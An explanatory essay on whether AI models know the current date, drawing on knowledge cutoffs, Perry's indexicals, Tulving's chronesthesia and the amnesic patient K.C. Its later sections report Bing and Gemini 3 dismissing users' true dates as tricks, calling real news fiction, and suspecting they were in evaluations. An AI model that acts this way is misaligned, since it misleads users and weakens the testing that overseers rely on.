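# Do AI systems know where they are in time? Knowledge cutoffs, the current date and Tulving's chronesthesia

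## What it takes for a language model to know the date

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing that stops at some date, and people then use the model for months or years afterwards. Someone who asks it whether a conference is over, or how long a law has been in force, wants an answer as of today, not as of the date the writing stops. Temporal self-location means representing what the date is now and which events are past or future relative to it. Doctors test it in patients by asking them what day it is. A language model can get the date from only a few sources.

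Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a large body of text well. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this sequence, with pre-training on a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated. After training, the weights stay fixed, even during conversations, so the model uses the same weights on release day and two years later.

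A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic published its system card on September 1, so the model was already two months behind when it came out. Older models fall much further behind. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ends in August 2023. These are the cutoffs that developers state, which can differ from the cutoff researchers measure by testing a model and from the one the model itself reports.

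### Four ways a date can reach a model

A language model's weights contain no clock. *Temporal Context Injection* (2026), an engineer's guide, explains that a model given no date still produces a year when asked, one that looks plausible given the dates in its training text. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, the newest of that text was 29 months old by early 2026. To give a better answer, a model has to get the date from the system prompt, a tool or a timestamp, or infer it.

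A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the conversation. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The version published for Claude Fable 5.1 has a slot for the current date and time and states the model's knowledge cutoff. It instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the date in the slot.

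Operators also use the prompt to correct particular factual errors. The prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Without that statement, according to the software developer Simon Willison, the model would answer that Trump was not president, partly because its training data covered his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic lists the 4.6 models' training data as running to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. The error probably persists because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff have the least coverage in the training data.

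Developers who use a model through an API, the interface by which other software calls it, cannot assume that it receives the current date. In the forum thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a developer whose application had to tell past events from future ones asked whether Google's Gemini models receive the date automatically, and was told that they do not. OpenAI, by contrast, advises developers working with GPT-5.5 to leave the date out of their prompts, because the model already has it.

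*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026) describes the trouble this convenience caused a developer who needed test runs to stay on a fixed day. A model with two dates in its input can follow either one. When the developer instructed several models to behave as though it were February 6, 2026, GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave February 12, with high confidence, and cited the system message.

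The second way some models can get the date is from a tool, such as a clock or a web search. This depends more on the product than on the model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), another forum thread, users found that the same model gave the correct date on Google's consumer site but a date in 2024 in AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, where tools are off unless the user switches them on. Even when a clock is available, the model has to call it, and a user who asks for a draft of a reminder for next Friday doesn't tell it to check the time.

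A third source is timestamps, the dates and times attached to messages, files and stored memories. They help only if the model treats them as evidence of the current date. The thread about Gemini 2.5 began when a programmer was debugging a script whose output carried dates in 2025. In its written reasoning, the model relied on the year it had inferred from training, described the correct dates as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the programmer's machine.

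A model must rely on inference when the other three are missing or when it discounts them. Its inference can be less crude than in that case. A careful model would start from its cutoff, add some months for the developer to finish and release it, and add more for the time that people keep using it. Based on the figures above, the true date could be anywhere from two months to nearly three years after the cutoff. Such reasoning can show that a later year is more likely than the cutoff year, but it cannot determine the day. Clues in the conversation, such as a mention of an unfamiliar product, can narrow the range.

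A model's description of its own timekeeping is poor evidence of how it arrived at a date. When a programmer stated that the day was April 3, 2025, Gemini 2.5 replied that it was April 3, 2024 according to its "internal system clock", though it had no such clock. *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (2025) recounts how a developer asked Gemini about the date two months later, through AI Studio and the API. Gemini replied that it had no built-in clock and could not know the date, but it could use the date once the developer wrote it into the system instruction. Gemini 3 later disputed at greater length that the year was 2025.

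### Why knowing many dates is not knowing which one is now

A language model can learn many dates from its training text without learning today's date. The philosopher John Perry identified the reason in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979), which describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon the professor is sitting motionless in an office, then gets up and goes. The belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain the change, because the professor held it all morning. The professor gets up because of a new belief, that the meeting starts *now*.

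"Now" is an indexical, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* defines as an expression whose content varies from one context of use to another. "I", "here" and "yesterday" are others. Perry claims that certain beliefs need an indexical and that nothing can replace it. If "noon" is substituted for "now", the professor's departure makes sense only if the professor also believes it is now noon, which brings the indexical back. The same is true of "I". Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped when he realized "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

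One could try to repair the older picture by allowing sentences like "My meeting starts now" to be true at some times and false at others. Perry replies with a variation on the story in which the professor, who studies indexicals, has written that sentence on the board and has believed for hours that it is true at noon. When noon arrives, there is still no reason to expect the professor to move. Other philosophers conclude that there are facts a person can express only at the moment they concern. Perry admits having no conclusive argument against such facts but prefers a simpler account, which separates *what* someone believes from the *state* in which they believe it. On either view, believing dated facts is not enough to make the professor leave for the meeting.

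Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs", and his example of two lost campers resembles the situation of a language model. The campers trust the same guidebook and agree on every sentence in it, but they disagree about which lake they are standing beside. Training text similarly doesn't tell a model what the current date is, because the millions of uses of "now" and "today" in it each refer to the moment when somebody wrote them.

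The point holds whether or not a language model has beliefs. Suppose someone runs the same weights in 2026 and again in 2028, and asks in the same words what year it is. The same weights and input yield the same range of possible outputs, but the right answer has changed. No training can make a fixed model reliably right both times unless something in its input changes with the date. In a later version of Perry's story, a committee member glances at her watch before dashing off to her meeting. For a model, the system prompt or a clock tool has to serve the same purpose. As with the professor's board, a sentence about "today" can be in the input without bearing on the present. When a model summarizes an old email, for example, "today" in the email refers to the day it was written, not the day of the summary.

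Events can be arranged in time in two ways. The first is by date. The 2024 US presidential election came before the inauguration of January 2025, and that order will never change, so a model can learn it once and keep it. The second is by whether events are past, present or future, which changes constantly. In Perry's example of the professor's meeting, the meeting will begin, then is beginning, then has begun. Its date stays the same, but the appropriate action changes from preparing to moving to apologizing.

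Someone who does not notice the change ends up like Rip Van Winkle. In Washington Irving's story (LibreTexts, *Rip Van Winkle*), Rip falls asleep while the country is still a province of Great Britain and wakes twenty years later, still loyal to the king. Perry says that Rip wakes in the same belief states in which he fell asleep, so most of what he believes about himself is now false.

Perry and the philosopher David Kaplan both use a version of the Rip Van Winkle story in which Rip thinks he has slept for a single night. *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?* (Bozickovic, 2005) sets out the dispute that followed. On the day he fell asleep, Rip believed "Today is a nice day". When he wakes, he naturally updates this to "Yesterday was a nice day". But he has slept for twenty years, so "yesterday" refers to the wrong day. Gareth Evans held that someone who loses track of time in this way has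 lost the original belief and only thinks he has kept it. Kaplan found that strange, since Rip surely remembers the day. Perry sides with Kaplan, because Rip can still think of the day he remembers as "that day", even though "yesterday" refers to a different one.

Branquinho's *The Problem of Cognitive Dynamics* supports much of this with a milder case. Jones notices at 11:58 p.m. that the day is fine. Three minutes later, Jones cannot tell whether midnight has passed, and so cannot say whether the fine day was today or yesterday, but surely still believes that it was fine. Branquinho concludes that memory can preserve a belief after its owner has lost track of time, and that the extreme case of losing such beliefs is amnesia, not Rip's long sleep.

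A model past its cutoff is more like Rip Van Winkle than an amnesiac. Its facts about 2023 and their order are as accurate as ever, but every "currently", "recently" or "next year" it attaches to them is wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Rip once knew the date and failed to update it, whereas a model never had its own "now" to update and has only the dates in other people's writing.

### Three questions about time

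To know where it is in time, a language model has to answer at least three questions, and it can get one right and another wrong. The first is what the date is now. The answer changes daily, so it has to come from the input or from a guess. The second is where the model's knowledge ends. This never changes for a given set of weights, but it is hard to learn from training text, because people wrote nearly all of that text before anyone had fixed the cutoff. Developers can supply the answer in post-training or in the system prompt. The third is how long ago a given event happened. To work this out, the model has to subtract the event's date, which it may well have learned, from the present date.

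A model that has the wrong current date will be wrong about how far away other dates are, even if it subtracts correctly. When the programmer first questioned Gemini 2.5's remark about dates "far in the future", the model apologized and said that April 3, 2025 was only about a year away. It had revised the interval but was still counting from April 2024. The programmer was writing on April 3, 2025, so the correct distance was zero.

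A model that places the present a year too early will generally underestimate the age of past events by a year. In April 2025, it would treat an event from April 2020 as four years old instead of five, an error a reader could easily miss. The error is more serious for events between the assumed date and the real one, because the model places them in the future. The inauguration of January 2025 took place ten weeks before the programmer wrote, but it was still more than nine months away from the date Gemini assumed.

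A person who gets the date wrong usually still remembers a past and expects a future. This leaves open whether locating oneself correctly in time is part of chronesthesia, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for the awareness of subjective time, or a separate capacity.

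## Patient K.C. and Tulving's concept of chronesthesia

Tulving developed his ideas about subjective time partly through conversations with a man who could no longer recall anything he had done or imagine anything he might do. Tulving called him N.N. in a 1985 paper, but most other publications call him K.C. He understood clocks and calendars. If he also knew what day it was, his case would show that a person can be right about where he is in time without chronesthesia.

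### What K.C. kept and what he lost

In October 1981, when K.C. was 30, he rode his motorcycle off the road on his way home from work. He was unconscious for about three days and did not return home until the following July. *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge* (Tulving, Schacter and colleagues, 1988) described extensive damage on both sides of his brain, including a large defect in the left frontal and parietal region. Other researchers found that on both sides he had also lost much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form new memories. According to *The case of K.C.* (2005), which reviews some twenty years of research, his ability to form new memories was as poor as that of any patient in the literature.

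Outside memory, K.C. was close to normal. He had an IQ of 94, read and wrote without trouble, could play a hand of bridge, and could hold a long question in mind for up to a minute. But he did no better than chance when researchers tested whether he recognized words and faces they had shown him.

K.C. still knew many facts about his own life, including his date of birth, the names of schools he had attended and the make of a car he had owned. He could find his family's summer cottage on a map and say how long it took to drive there in weekend traffic. He knew that he had spent a lot of time there, but he could not recall a single visit. He also remembered nothing of a week in 1979 when he and some 240,000 other people had to leave their area because a freight train carrying deadly chemicals had derailed near his home.

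Tulving explained this contrast with a distinction he had introduced in 1972. Episodic memory is memory of events one has lived through, and semantic memory is knowledge of facts, which can include facts about oneself. When researchers asked K.C. about the saddest moment of his life, he said it was when his brother died. Since he remembered nothing about the death, Tulving and colleagues conclude that he inferred the answer from facts he knew. Although he had been an avid reader, he could never name the most interesting book he had read, because he had no fact from which to infer it.

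Critics offered a simpler explanation, that facts survive brain damage better because people go over them more often than single events. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, concedes that this is logically possible, but points out that K.C. could tell stalactites from stalagmites, a distinction he is unlikely to have rehearsed much, and could not recall being evacuated from his home. Two experiments tested the question under more controlled conditions. In one, researchers taught K.C. 64 three-word sentences, and in the other, 96 joke definitions, such as "a servant in name only" for a bridesmaid. He slowly learned much of the material and retained it for weeks and months, without remembering any of the laboratory visits. Other researchers still attribute such learning to a small remnant of episodic memory that tests fail to detect.

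K.C. could picture his own future no better than he could recall his past. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reproduces part of the 1985 conversation in which Tulving asked him what he would be doing tomorrow. After 15 seconds K.C. said he didn't know. He could repeat the question, so he had not forgotten it. When Tulving asked what his mind was like as he tried to think about it, he said "Blank, I guess", and compared it to being told to find a chair in a room with nothing in it. Tulving reports in *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory* that K.C. described the blanks of his past and future as "the same kind of blankness".

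Ordinary forgetting could explain why K.C. did not know his plans, but not why he could not make up a plausible afternoon. Tulving concluded that a single capacity serves both remembering one's past and imagining one's future. The damage to K.C.'s frontal lobes complicates that conclusion. He almost never started an optional activity on his own, and he did not respond to broad requests such as writing a summary of his life. An open question about tomorrow is similarly broad. But he gave good descriptions of how people go to a restaurant or change a flat tire, so he could produce a sequence of actions when it did not have to come from his own life.

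### Clocks, calendars and the date

K.C. knew what most people know about physical time, including its units and how clocks and calendars measure it. Tulving distinguishes *knowing* time in this way from *experiencing* it, which K.C. could not do. Tulving considers such knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" for remembering an event as having happened at a particular time.

K.C.'s case shows that a person can understand calendar time without being capable of mental time travel, the ability to re-experience one's past or imagine one's future. It does not show whether a person can know today's date without that ability, because the 1988 case report, Tulving's two later accounts and the paper by Craver and colleagues do not record whether K.C. could give the date.

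The closest evidence suggests that K.C. was poor at locating himself in time. Craver and colleagues report that he consistently underestimated his age by about ten years. He knew his date of birth, so if he calculated his age from it, he must have placed the present about ten years too early. But he may simply have given an age that seemed right. His estimate had still increased since the accident. He was in his fifties by 2005, so if he had still thought he was 30, his age at the accident, he would have been wrong by more than twenty years.

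Researchers also asked K.C. to place 15 events from his life between 1960 and 1981 on a timeline. He put ten in the correct order. Four of the other five were unknown to him, including three accidents in which he had lost consciousness. He placed even the correctly ordered events too close to the present. Craver and colleagues suggest that this might be because he was wrong about his age. Similarly, a language model that places the present a year too early underestimates how long ago past events happened. But K.C. also placed the events too close to one another, and being wrong about the present would not by itself shorten the gaps between them.

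K.C.'s amnesia could explain why he got his age wrong, without appealing to chronesthesia. People keep track of the year by repeatedly taking in new information, which he could barely do. He might have learned the year through repetition, as he learned the joke definitions, but the day's date would have changed before he learned it. Since he could read and understood calendars, he could presumably have found the date on a wall calendar and kept it in mind for a minute. But nothing in the case suggests that knowing the date would have filled in the blank when he thought about tomorrow.

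### How Tulving defined awareness of subjective time

In 1972, Tulving first defined episodic memory as a system that stores information about "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. By 1999 he was defining it as the system that lets a person travel mentally through subjective time and re-experience past events.

Hoerl and McCormack (2024), in *The history of episodic memory*, argue that Tulving's basic idea changed less than his wording. In his 1972 chapter, Tulving already required episodic memories to refer to the rememberer's own life. He drew on a 1959 book by Robert Reiff and Martin Scheerer, who distinguished memories that come with an experience of one's own continuity through time from memories that do not. Reiff and Scheerer counted knowledge of when events happened among the memories without that experience. Hoerl and McCormack suggest that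 Tulving at first avoided the language of experience because many psychologists were then hostile to studying consciousness.

In his 1983 book, *Elements of Episodic Memory*, Tulving wrote that episodic memory refers each event to an instant, date or period, but that "the referent is not chronological time or calendar time" (Hoerl and McCormack quote the passage in full). The referent is the person's present when the event happens, and their own past when they recall it. A person can therefore relive a first visit to the Louvre without knowing what year it was. Knowing exactly when the French revolutionaries guillotined the chemist Lavoisier is semantic knowledge. Tulving held that semantic memory handles concepts of time like any other concepts.

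Tulving later described episodic memory as a combination of a self, autonoetic awareness and subjectively sensed time. The self is the traveler in mental time travel. Tulving thought that chimpanzees, which can recognize themselves in a mirror, might have a self that exists only in the present. Autonoetic awareness makes remembering an event feel different from looking at the world, imagining something or dreaming. Subjectively sensed time is the time in which the remembered event happened and the person's future will happen.

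Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, define autonoetic ("self-knowing") consciousness as the capacity to represent and become aware of one's subjective experiences in the past, present and future. They contrast it with noetic ("knowing") awareness, which accompanies the recall of facts. Healthy people have both. In experiments, people who recognize a word from a list can report whether they remember seeing it or just know that it was there. A correct answer alone does not show which kind of awareness produced it.

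Tulving introduced chronesthesia as a separate concept in a 2002 chapter, describing it as the capability that makes thinking about subjective time possible. In the passage Hoerl and McCormack quote, he says that autonoetic consciousness and chronesthesia both imply awareness of oneself in time, but that the first emphasizes the self, "albeit in subjective time", while the second emphasizes subjective time, "albeit in relation to self". A person remembering a childhood birthday party would use autonoetic consciousness in being aware that she was the one there, and chronesthesia in being aware that the party was in the past. Researchers have since disputed whether chronesthesia can be split into parts.

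Subjective time, like the "now" of a person asking the date, depends on an observer. Manning, Cassel and Cassel (2013), in *St. Augustine's Reflections on Memory and Time*, explain that the past and future of subjective time exist only in relation to an observer, because physics does not single out any moment as the present. But none of Tulving's definitions requires the observer to know the current date.

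### One walk at three times

Tulving and four other researchers looked for chronesthesia in the brain (Nyberg, Kim and colleagues, 2010, *Consciousness of subjective time in the brain*). Remembering a party and imagining a vacation differ in much more than time, so the researchers kept the imagined event the same and changed only when it was supposed to take place.

The participants were five healthy women aged 26 to 30. Each chose four short walks she had taken many times in a familiar place. During a scan, she closed her eyes for 30 seconds and imagined taking one of the walks yesterday, right now or tomorrow. In a fourth condition, she remembered a time she had actually taken it. In a fifth, she counted backward by threes, as a comparison task that involved no walk. Each woman completed four sessions on separate days over two weeks. After every walk, she rated how well she had imagined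 or remembered it on a four-point scale, and on average more than 80% of the ratings were in the top two grades.

The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Part of the left parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, was more active when the women imagined taking the walk yesterday or tomorrow, or remembered it, than when they imagined taking it now. Parts of the left frontal cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus showed a similar pattern. The result was much the same when the researchers left out the remembered walks. Brain activity did not differ significantly between yesterday and tomorrow, which fits Tulving's view that one capacity serves both past and future. Activity in the hippocampus showed no difference between the present and other times.

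Nyberg and colleagues call the study preliminary. Repeated scans, 20 sessions in all, made each woman's results more dependable, but five women are too few to show how common the pattern is. The researchers also noted marked differences between the women and between one woman's sessions. They did not correct their reported statistical thresholds for the large number of brain locations they compared, which makes chance findings more likely.

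The null result for the hippocampus deserves more weight than the one for yesterday versus tomorrow. The researchers found no hippocampal effect even with a very lenient threshold, though a study of this size could have missed a small one. They compared yesterday with tomorrow using a threshold ten times stricter, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

The choice of participants raises another problem. All of them knew what the study was about and had trained in a mock scanner, and people who doubted that they could perform the tasks excluded themselves. The researchers needed participants who could imagine the same walk at different times, but their only evidence that the women had done this was the women's own ratings. The women also knew that they were lying in a scanner, not out walking. Imagining the walk "right now" contradicted their situation, while imagining it yesterday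 did not, and this could account for some of the difference in brain activity.

Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire offered a competing explanation that does not involve subjective time. They argued that remembering the past and imagining the future engage similar brain regions because both require scene construction, which means assembling people, objects and places into a coherent setting. Imagining fictitious experiences not set in one's past or future produces largely the same activity. Nyberg and colleagues reply that their participants constructed the same scene in every condition, so scene construction cannot explain why brain activity differed between the present and other times.

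That is a good reply if the scenes were equally detailed, and it is the main strength of the design. But it applies only to the extra activity for yesterday and tomorrow. Scene construction may still explain most of what remembering and imagining have in common, as well as K.C.'s blank future. He could visualize a single landmark, Toronto's CN Tower, and describe it accurately, but to picture what he would do tomorrow, he would have had to imagine a whole setting with himself in it.

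The women did not need to know the date to do any of this. "Yesterday" means the day before the present one, so a participant who thought that Tuesday was Wednesday could have followed every instruction. At most, the experiment identified brain activity that accompanies thinking about times other than the present, and it did not test whether the participants knew what day it was.

### Was K.C. stuck in time?

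The 1988 report describes K.C. as apparently living in a "permanent present", and others have used similar language about people with amnesia. In Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, the philosopher Carl Craver objects that such claims sound empirical although nobody had tested what these patients know about time. He and his colleagues Donna Kwan, Chloe Steindam and Shayna Rosenbaum set out to show how much K.C. did know.

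K.C. understood that events can be arranged in time by date, which philosophers call the B-series, and as past, present or future, which they call the A-series. When asked about these, he defined the future as events that haven't happened yet, said that the past could not be changed, and explained that a future event will not stay in the future "because time moves on". When asked what time travel meant, he suggested taking a body and moving it to a previous era.

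A person might answer such questions correctly without caring about the future, so the researchers also looked at K.C.'s attitudes and choices. On a questionnaire about time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and scored high for orientation toward the future. He also chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, with amounts up to $2,000 and delays up to ten years. He was willing to wait if the later reward was big enough, and his choices resembled those of 18 people without amnesia. They did not fit the pattern expected of someone trapped in the present, who should almost always take the money now, or of someone with no sense of time, who should always take the larger sum.

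The last test concerned regret and used the Allais paradox, in which people tend to prefer a guaranteed prize to a slightly riskier bet with a better average payoff, but reverse that preference when neither option is guaranteed. One explanation is that they expect to regret giving up a sure thing. K.C. showed the same reversal. He could also say what regret was, but he could not give an example from his own life. His choices are only indirect evidence that he anticipated regret, because people might favor certainty for other reasons.

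Craver and colleagues conclude that it is a stretch to say K.C. lacked awareness of time in general, and they attribute that claim to shifting definitions of "temporal consciousness." If the term means only remembering one's experiences and imagining future ones, K.C. lacked it. But Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte, whose work Craver and colleagues criticize, also include being oriented in one's present world. Putting mental time travel and knowing where one is in time under one definition does not mean that a person who loses one must lose the other.

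Much of this evidence is compatible with Tulving's position. He had already written that K.C. understood physical time, and correct answers about the past and future may come from semantic memory. The choices about money are harder to reconcile with his position because they show that K.C. gave weight to his own future, though a person could make them by reasoning that more money is better and that waiting is a drawback. The findings do rule out the idea that only the present existed for K.C. He knew that he had a past and a future, and he knew the rough order of events in his life, even though he could not mentally revisit his past or imagine his future.

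Craver and colleagues also favor explaining the deficit as a problem with constructing scenes, because other patients with this kind of amnesia have trouble imagining scenes of any sort, and some have trouble retelling familiar stories. The ability to construct scenes may be largely independent of the ability to place events in the past or future.

### Patients who get the year wrong

In the opposite pattern, a person could relive the past and imagine the future but would be wrong about the date. Disorientation in time is common enough that doctors routinely test for it when they suspect confusion or dementia. It also occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. When asked what year it is, some patients name one from long ago.

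Such a patient is at best an imperfect reverse of K.C., because Korsakoff's syndrome damages much else in memory. Suppose that a woman in 2002 says it is 1980, describes her 1975 wedding in vivid detail and talks about what she will do next summer. She would appear to have mental time travel without the correct date. But *Disorders of memory* (2002) treats Korsakoff's syndrome as a form of the amnesic syndrome, in which memory and learning suffer "out of all proportion to other cognitive functions" in a patient who is alert and responsive.

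The woman may say 1980 because she remembers little that happened later. Given what she remembers, 1980 could be a sensible answer, just as a language model with no newer information may give a year near its knowledge cutoff. If someone corrects her, she may forget the correction within minutes. Her mistake would then show that she lacks up-to-date information, but reveal little about her awareness of subjective time.

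Her account of the wedding is also hard to interpret. K.C. correctly named the saddest moment of his life without remembering it, and a patient can learn a family story well enough to tell it as a memory. To distinguish a memory from a learned story, researchers ask whether the patient knows the circumstances of the event and can add details. Even these questions are not conclusive in Korsakoff's syndrome, because some patients sincerely report events that never happened.

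People can also get the date wrong for other reasons, such as poor attention or weeks in a hospital ward where every day is alike. A clearer comparison would need someone who remembers recent events normally but is persistently wrong about the year, or someone with K.C.'s amnesia who can reliably work out the year without being told.

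## Gemini 3 and the refusal to believe it was 2025

A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who names the wrong year may forget a correction within minutes, whereas a correction given to a chatbot normally stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. Even so, chatbots from two companies have argued at length with users who told them the right year.

The first was Microsoft's. In February 2023, days after the company announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, a user asked it where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was December 16, 2022. When the user asked for the date, Bing correctly gave February 12, 2023. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, quotes Bing as saying, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

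When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing apologized for its mistake, changed the year to give the date as February 12, 2022, and said the film was about ten months away. When the user's phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone had a virus or the wrong settings. It finally told the user to admit being wrong, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Willison (2023), in *Bing*, considered whether the screenshots were a prank but judged them genuine because they resembled other strange conversations people were reporting at the time.

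Bing had the right date but abandoned it, apparently because it conflicted with an outdated description of the film. According to instructions that several people extracted from the chatbot, its internal knowledge ended at some point in 2021, when anyone writing about the film would have called it upcoming.

### Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3

*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Google's new model on November 18, 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it the day before, through early access. He described the result in a post on X, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year*.

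Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. It rejected this and kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He then gave it articles and images from 2025, and it accused him of faking them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the supposed giveaways. When he showed it Google image search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated.

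Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and concluded that he had been right. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model expressed astonishment and apologized.

Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model had some reason to favor it over the date a user gave. If it gave no date, the model could rely only on its training data, which Digital Watch says ran through 2024. It's unclear from Karpathy's description which it was.

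The search results and Karpathy's articles both came from the internet and supported the same conclusion, but Karpathy had supplied the articles himself. A user can fake an article before pasting it into a conversation, but cannot easily fake what a search tool returns. The model's change of mind makes sense if it had been doubting Karpathy's honesty more than the contents of the articles.

### Real news as fiction or a test

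Gemini 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a summary of that reasoning. Some users found that the model answered normally while treating the present as imaginary in its reasoning.

Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit part of her newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model placed the real world in 2023 or 2024, treated the date as part of a "purely fictional scenario", and doubted that OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already on the market, was real. It decided to edit for flow, clarity and internal consistency, and its suggestions gave no hint that it had taken the newsletter for fiction.

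In February 2026, another user collected similar examples with search turned on. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described news reports from 2026 as signs of an alternate reality or satire. Asked about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 as speculative. When asked about the vice president hosting a show from the White House, it concluded that the search results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it. It cited the stated date, February 12, 2026, as further support.

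The same user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. This time the model's reasoning included the possibilities that its clock was wrong, that the user wanted predictions, and that it was in a special testing mode. It ended by interpreting the request as one for a forecast written as current news.

These reports are anecdotes. People post the conversations that surprise them, and nobody has counted the ordinary ones they don't post. The reasoning shown to users is also a summary, which may not match the process that produced the answer. The February user said that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and complained mainly about how much time and text it took to get there.

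But a mistaken assumption can go unnoticed when the answer is reasonable. An editor who takes a news report for fiction will check it for contradictions but may not check whether it is true. Blair would have had no reason to suspect the mistake from the edits alone.

Blair found that Gemini 3 suspected it was being tested even when nothing in the task involved recent events. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was in an evaluation at anywhere from 10% to 65%. Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in real use, and the results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Mistaking a real task for a test could do more damage, because the model might ignore real consequences.

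Blair suggests that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, so it came to expect them everywhere. Someone responding to the February examples suggested that the suspicion is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. Such attacks often work by convincing the model of something strange about its situation, so training it to resist them might also make it resist strange but true information. These explanations are guesses, and both could be right.

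A third possible cause is how Gemini 3 handles conflicts between its prompt and its training. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a hypothetical scenario contradicts real-world facts. Its example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional. A model with data from 2024 may mistake a prompt that mentions GPT-5 or a second Trump term for another such scenario, even though the prompt describes the present.

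### Estimating the date from a knowledge cutoff

Gemini 3 should have expected a date well after its cutoff, even before it saw any evidence. It should have added the gap between cutoff and release to its cutoff date, plus part of the time a model stays in use. Developers publish the dates needed to estimate both, and a model can learn those dates from its training text for earlier models, though not for itself.

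The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release varies. It was two months for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, just over four months later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out that October, seven and a half months later. The average for the three models is about five months.

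Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates on which the company withdraws its models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in use for 12 months from the date in its name, and Claude 3.5 Haiku for 16. Anthropic scheduled Claude 3 Haiku to retire after about 25 months. The average for the three models is about 18 months.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3 Flash. If a model with a cutoff at the end of that month took five months to release, it would come out at the end of June 2025, and 18 months of use would run to the end of 2026. If people used it equally often throughout, a third of its conversations would take place in 2025 and two thirds in 2026. The midpoint would be the end of March 2026, 14 months after the cutoff, so that is a sensible guess for the current date.

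This estimate is rough because it applies Anthropic's intervals to a Google model. Google released Gemini 3 more than nine months after that cutoff, which would move the midpoint to August 2026, but many users switch as soon as a newer model appears, which would make the midpoint earlier. No choice of intervals produces 2024, because nobody can talk to a model before its developer has finished training it. The cutoff is the earliest conceivable date for a conversation, and about the least likely.

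This method depends on the model knowing its own cutoff. Models often misjudge it, and any error there shifts the whole estimate.

### How good evidence becomes a suspected trick

A poor starting estimate can also distort everything that comes after it. Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In the version for odds, with 2025 and 2024 as the only candidates, it is:

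odds of 2025 after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if it is 2025 ÷ chance of the evidence if it is 2024)

Suppose a user says it is 2025 and pastes in a news article from that year. If it really is 2025, half of such users might do this, to use invented numbers. If it is still 2024, the user would have to fake the article, which perhaps one in 200 would do. Dividing 50% by 0.5% gives 100, so the article multiplies the odds that it is 2025 by 100.

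A model that has made a sensible estimate might start out 95% sure that it is 2025, or odds of 19 to 1, leaving 5% for the possibility that it is wrong about its own cutoff. The article raises those odds to 1,900 to 1, or 99.95%, so the model accepts the date and continues the conversation.

Another model starts by assigning a 99.999% probability to the year being 2024, so the odds of 2025 are 1 to 100,000. The same article improves those odds to 1 to 1,000. The model has updated correctly, yet it still assigns a 99.9% probability to 2024. If it is 2024, the article must be fake. Before the user pasted it in, the model put the chance of receiving a fake at about half a percent, and now it puts the chance that it has received one at nearly 100%. The more convincing the article looks, the more effort the model infers the user put into faking it.

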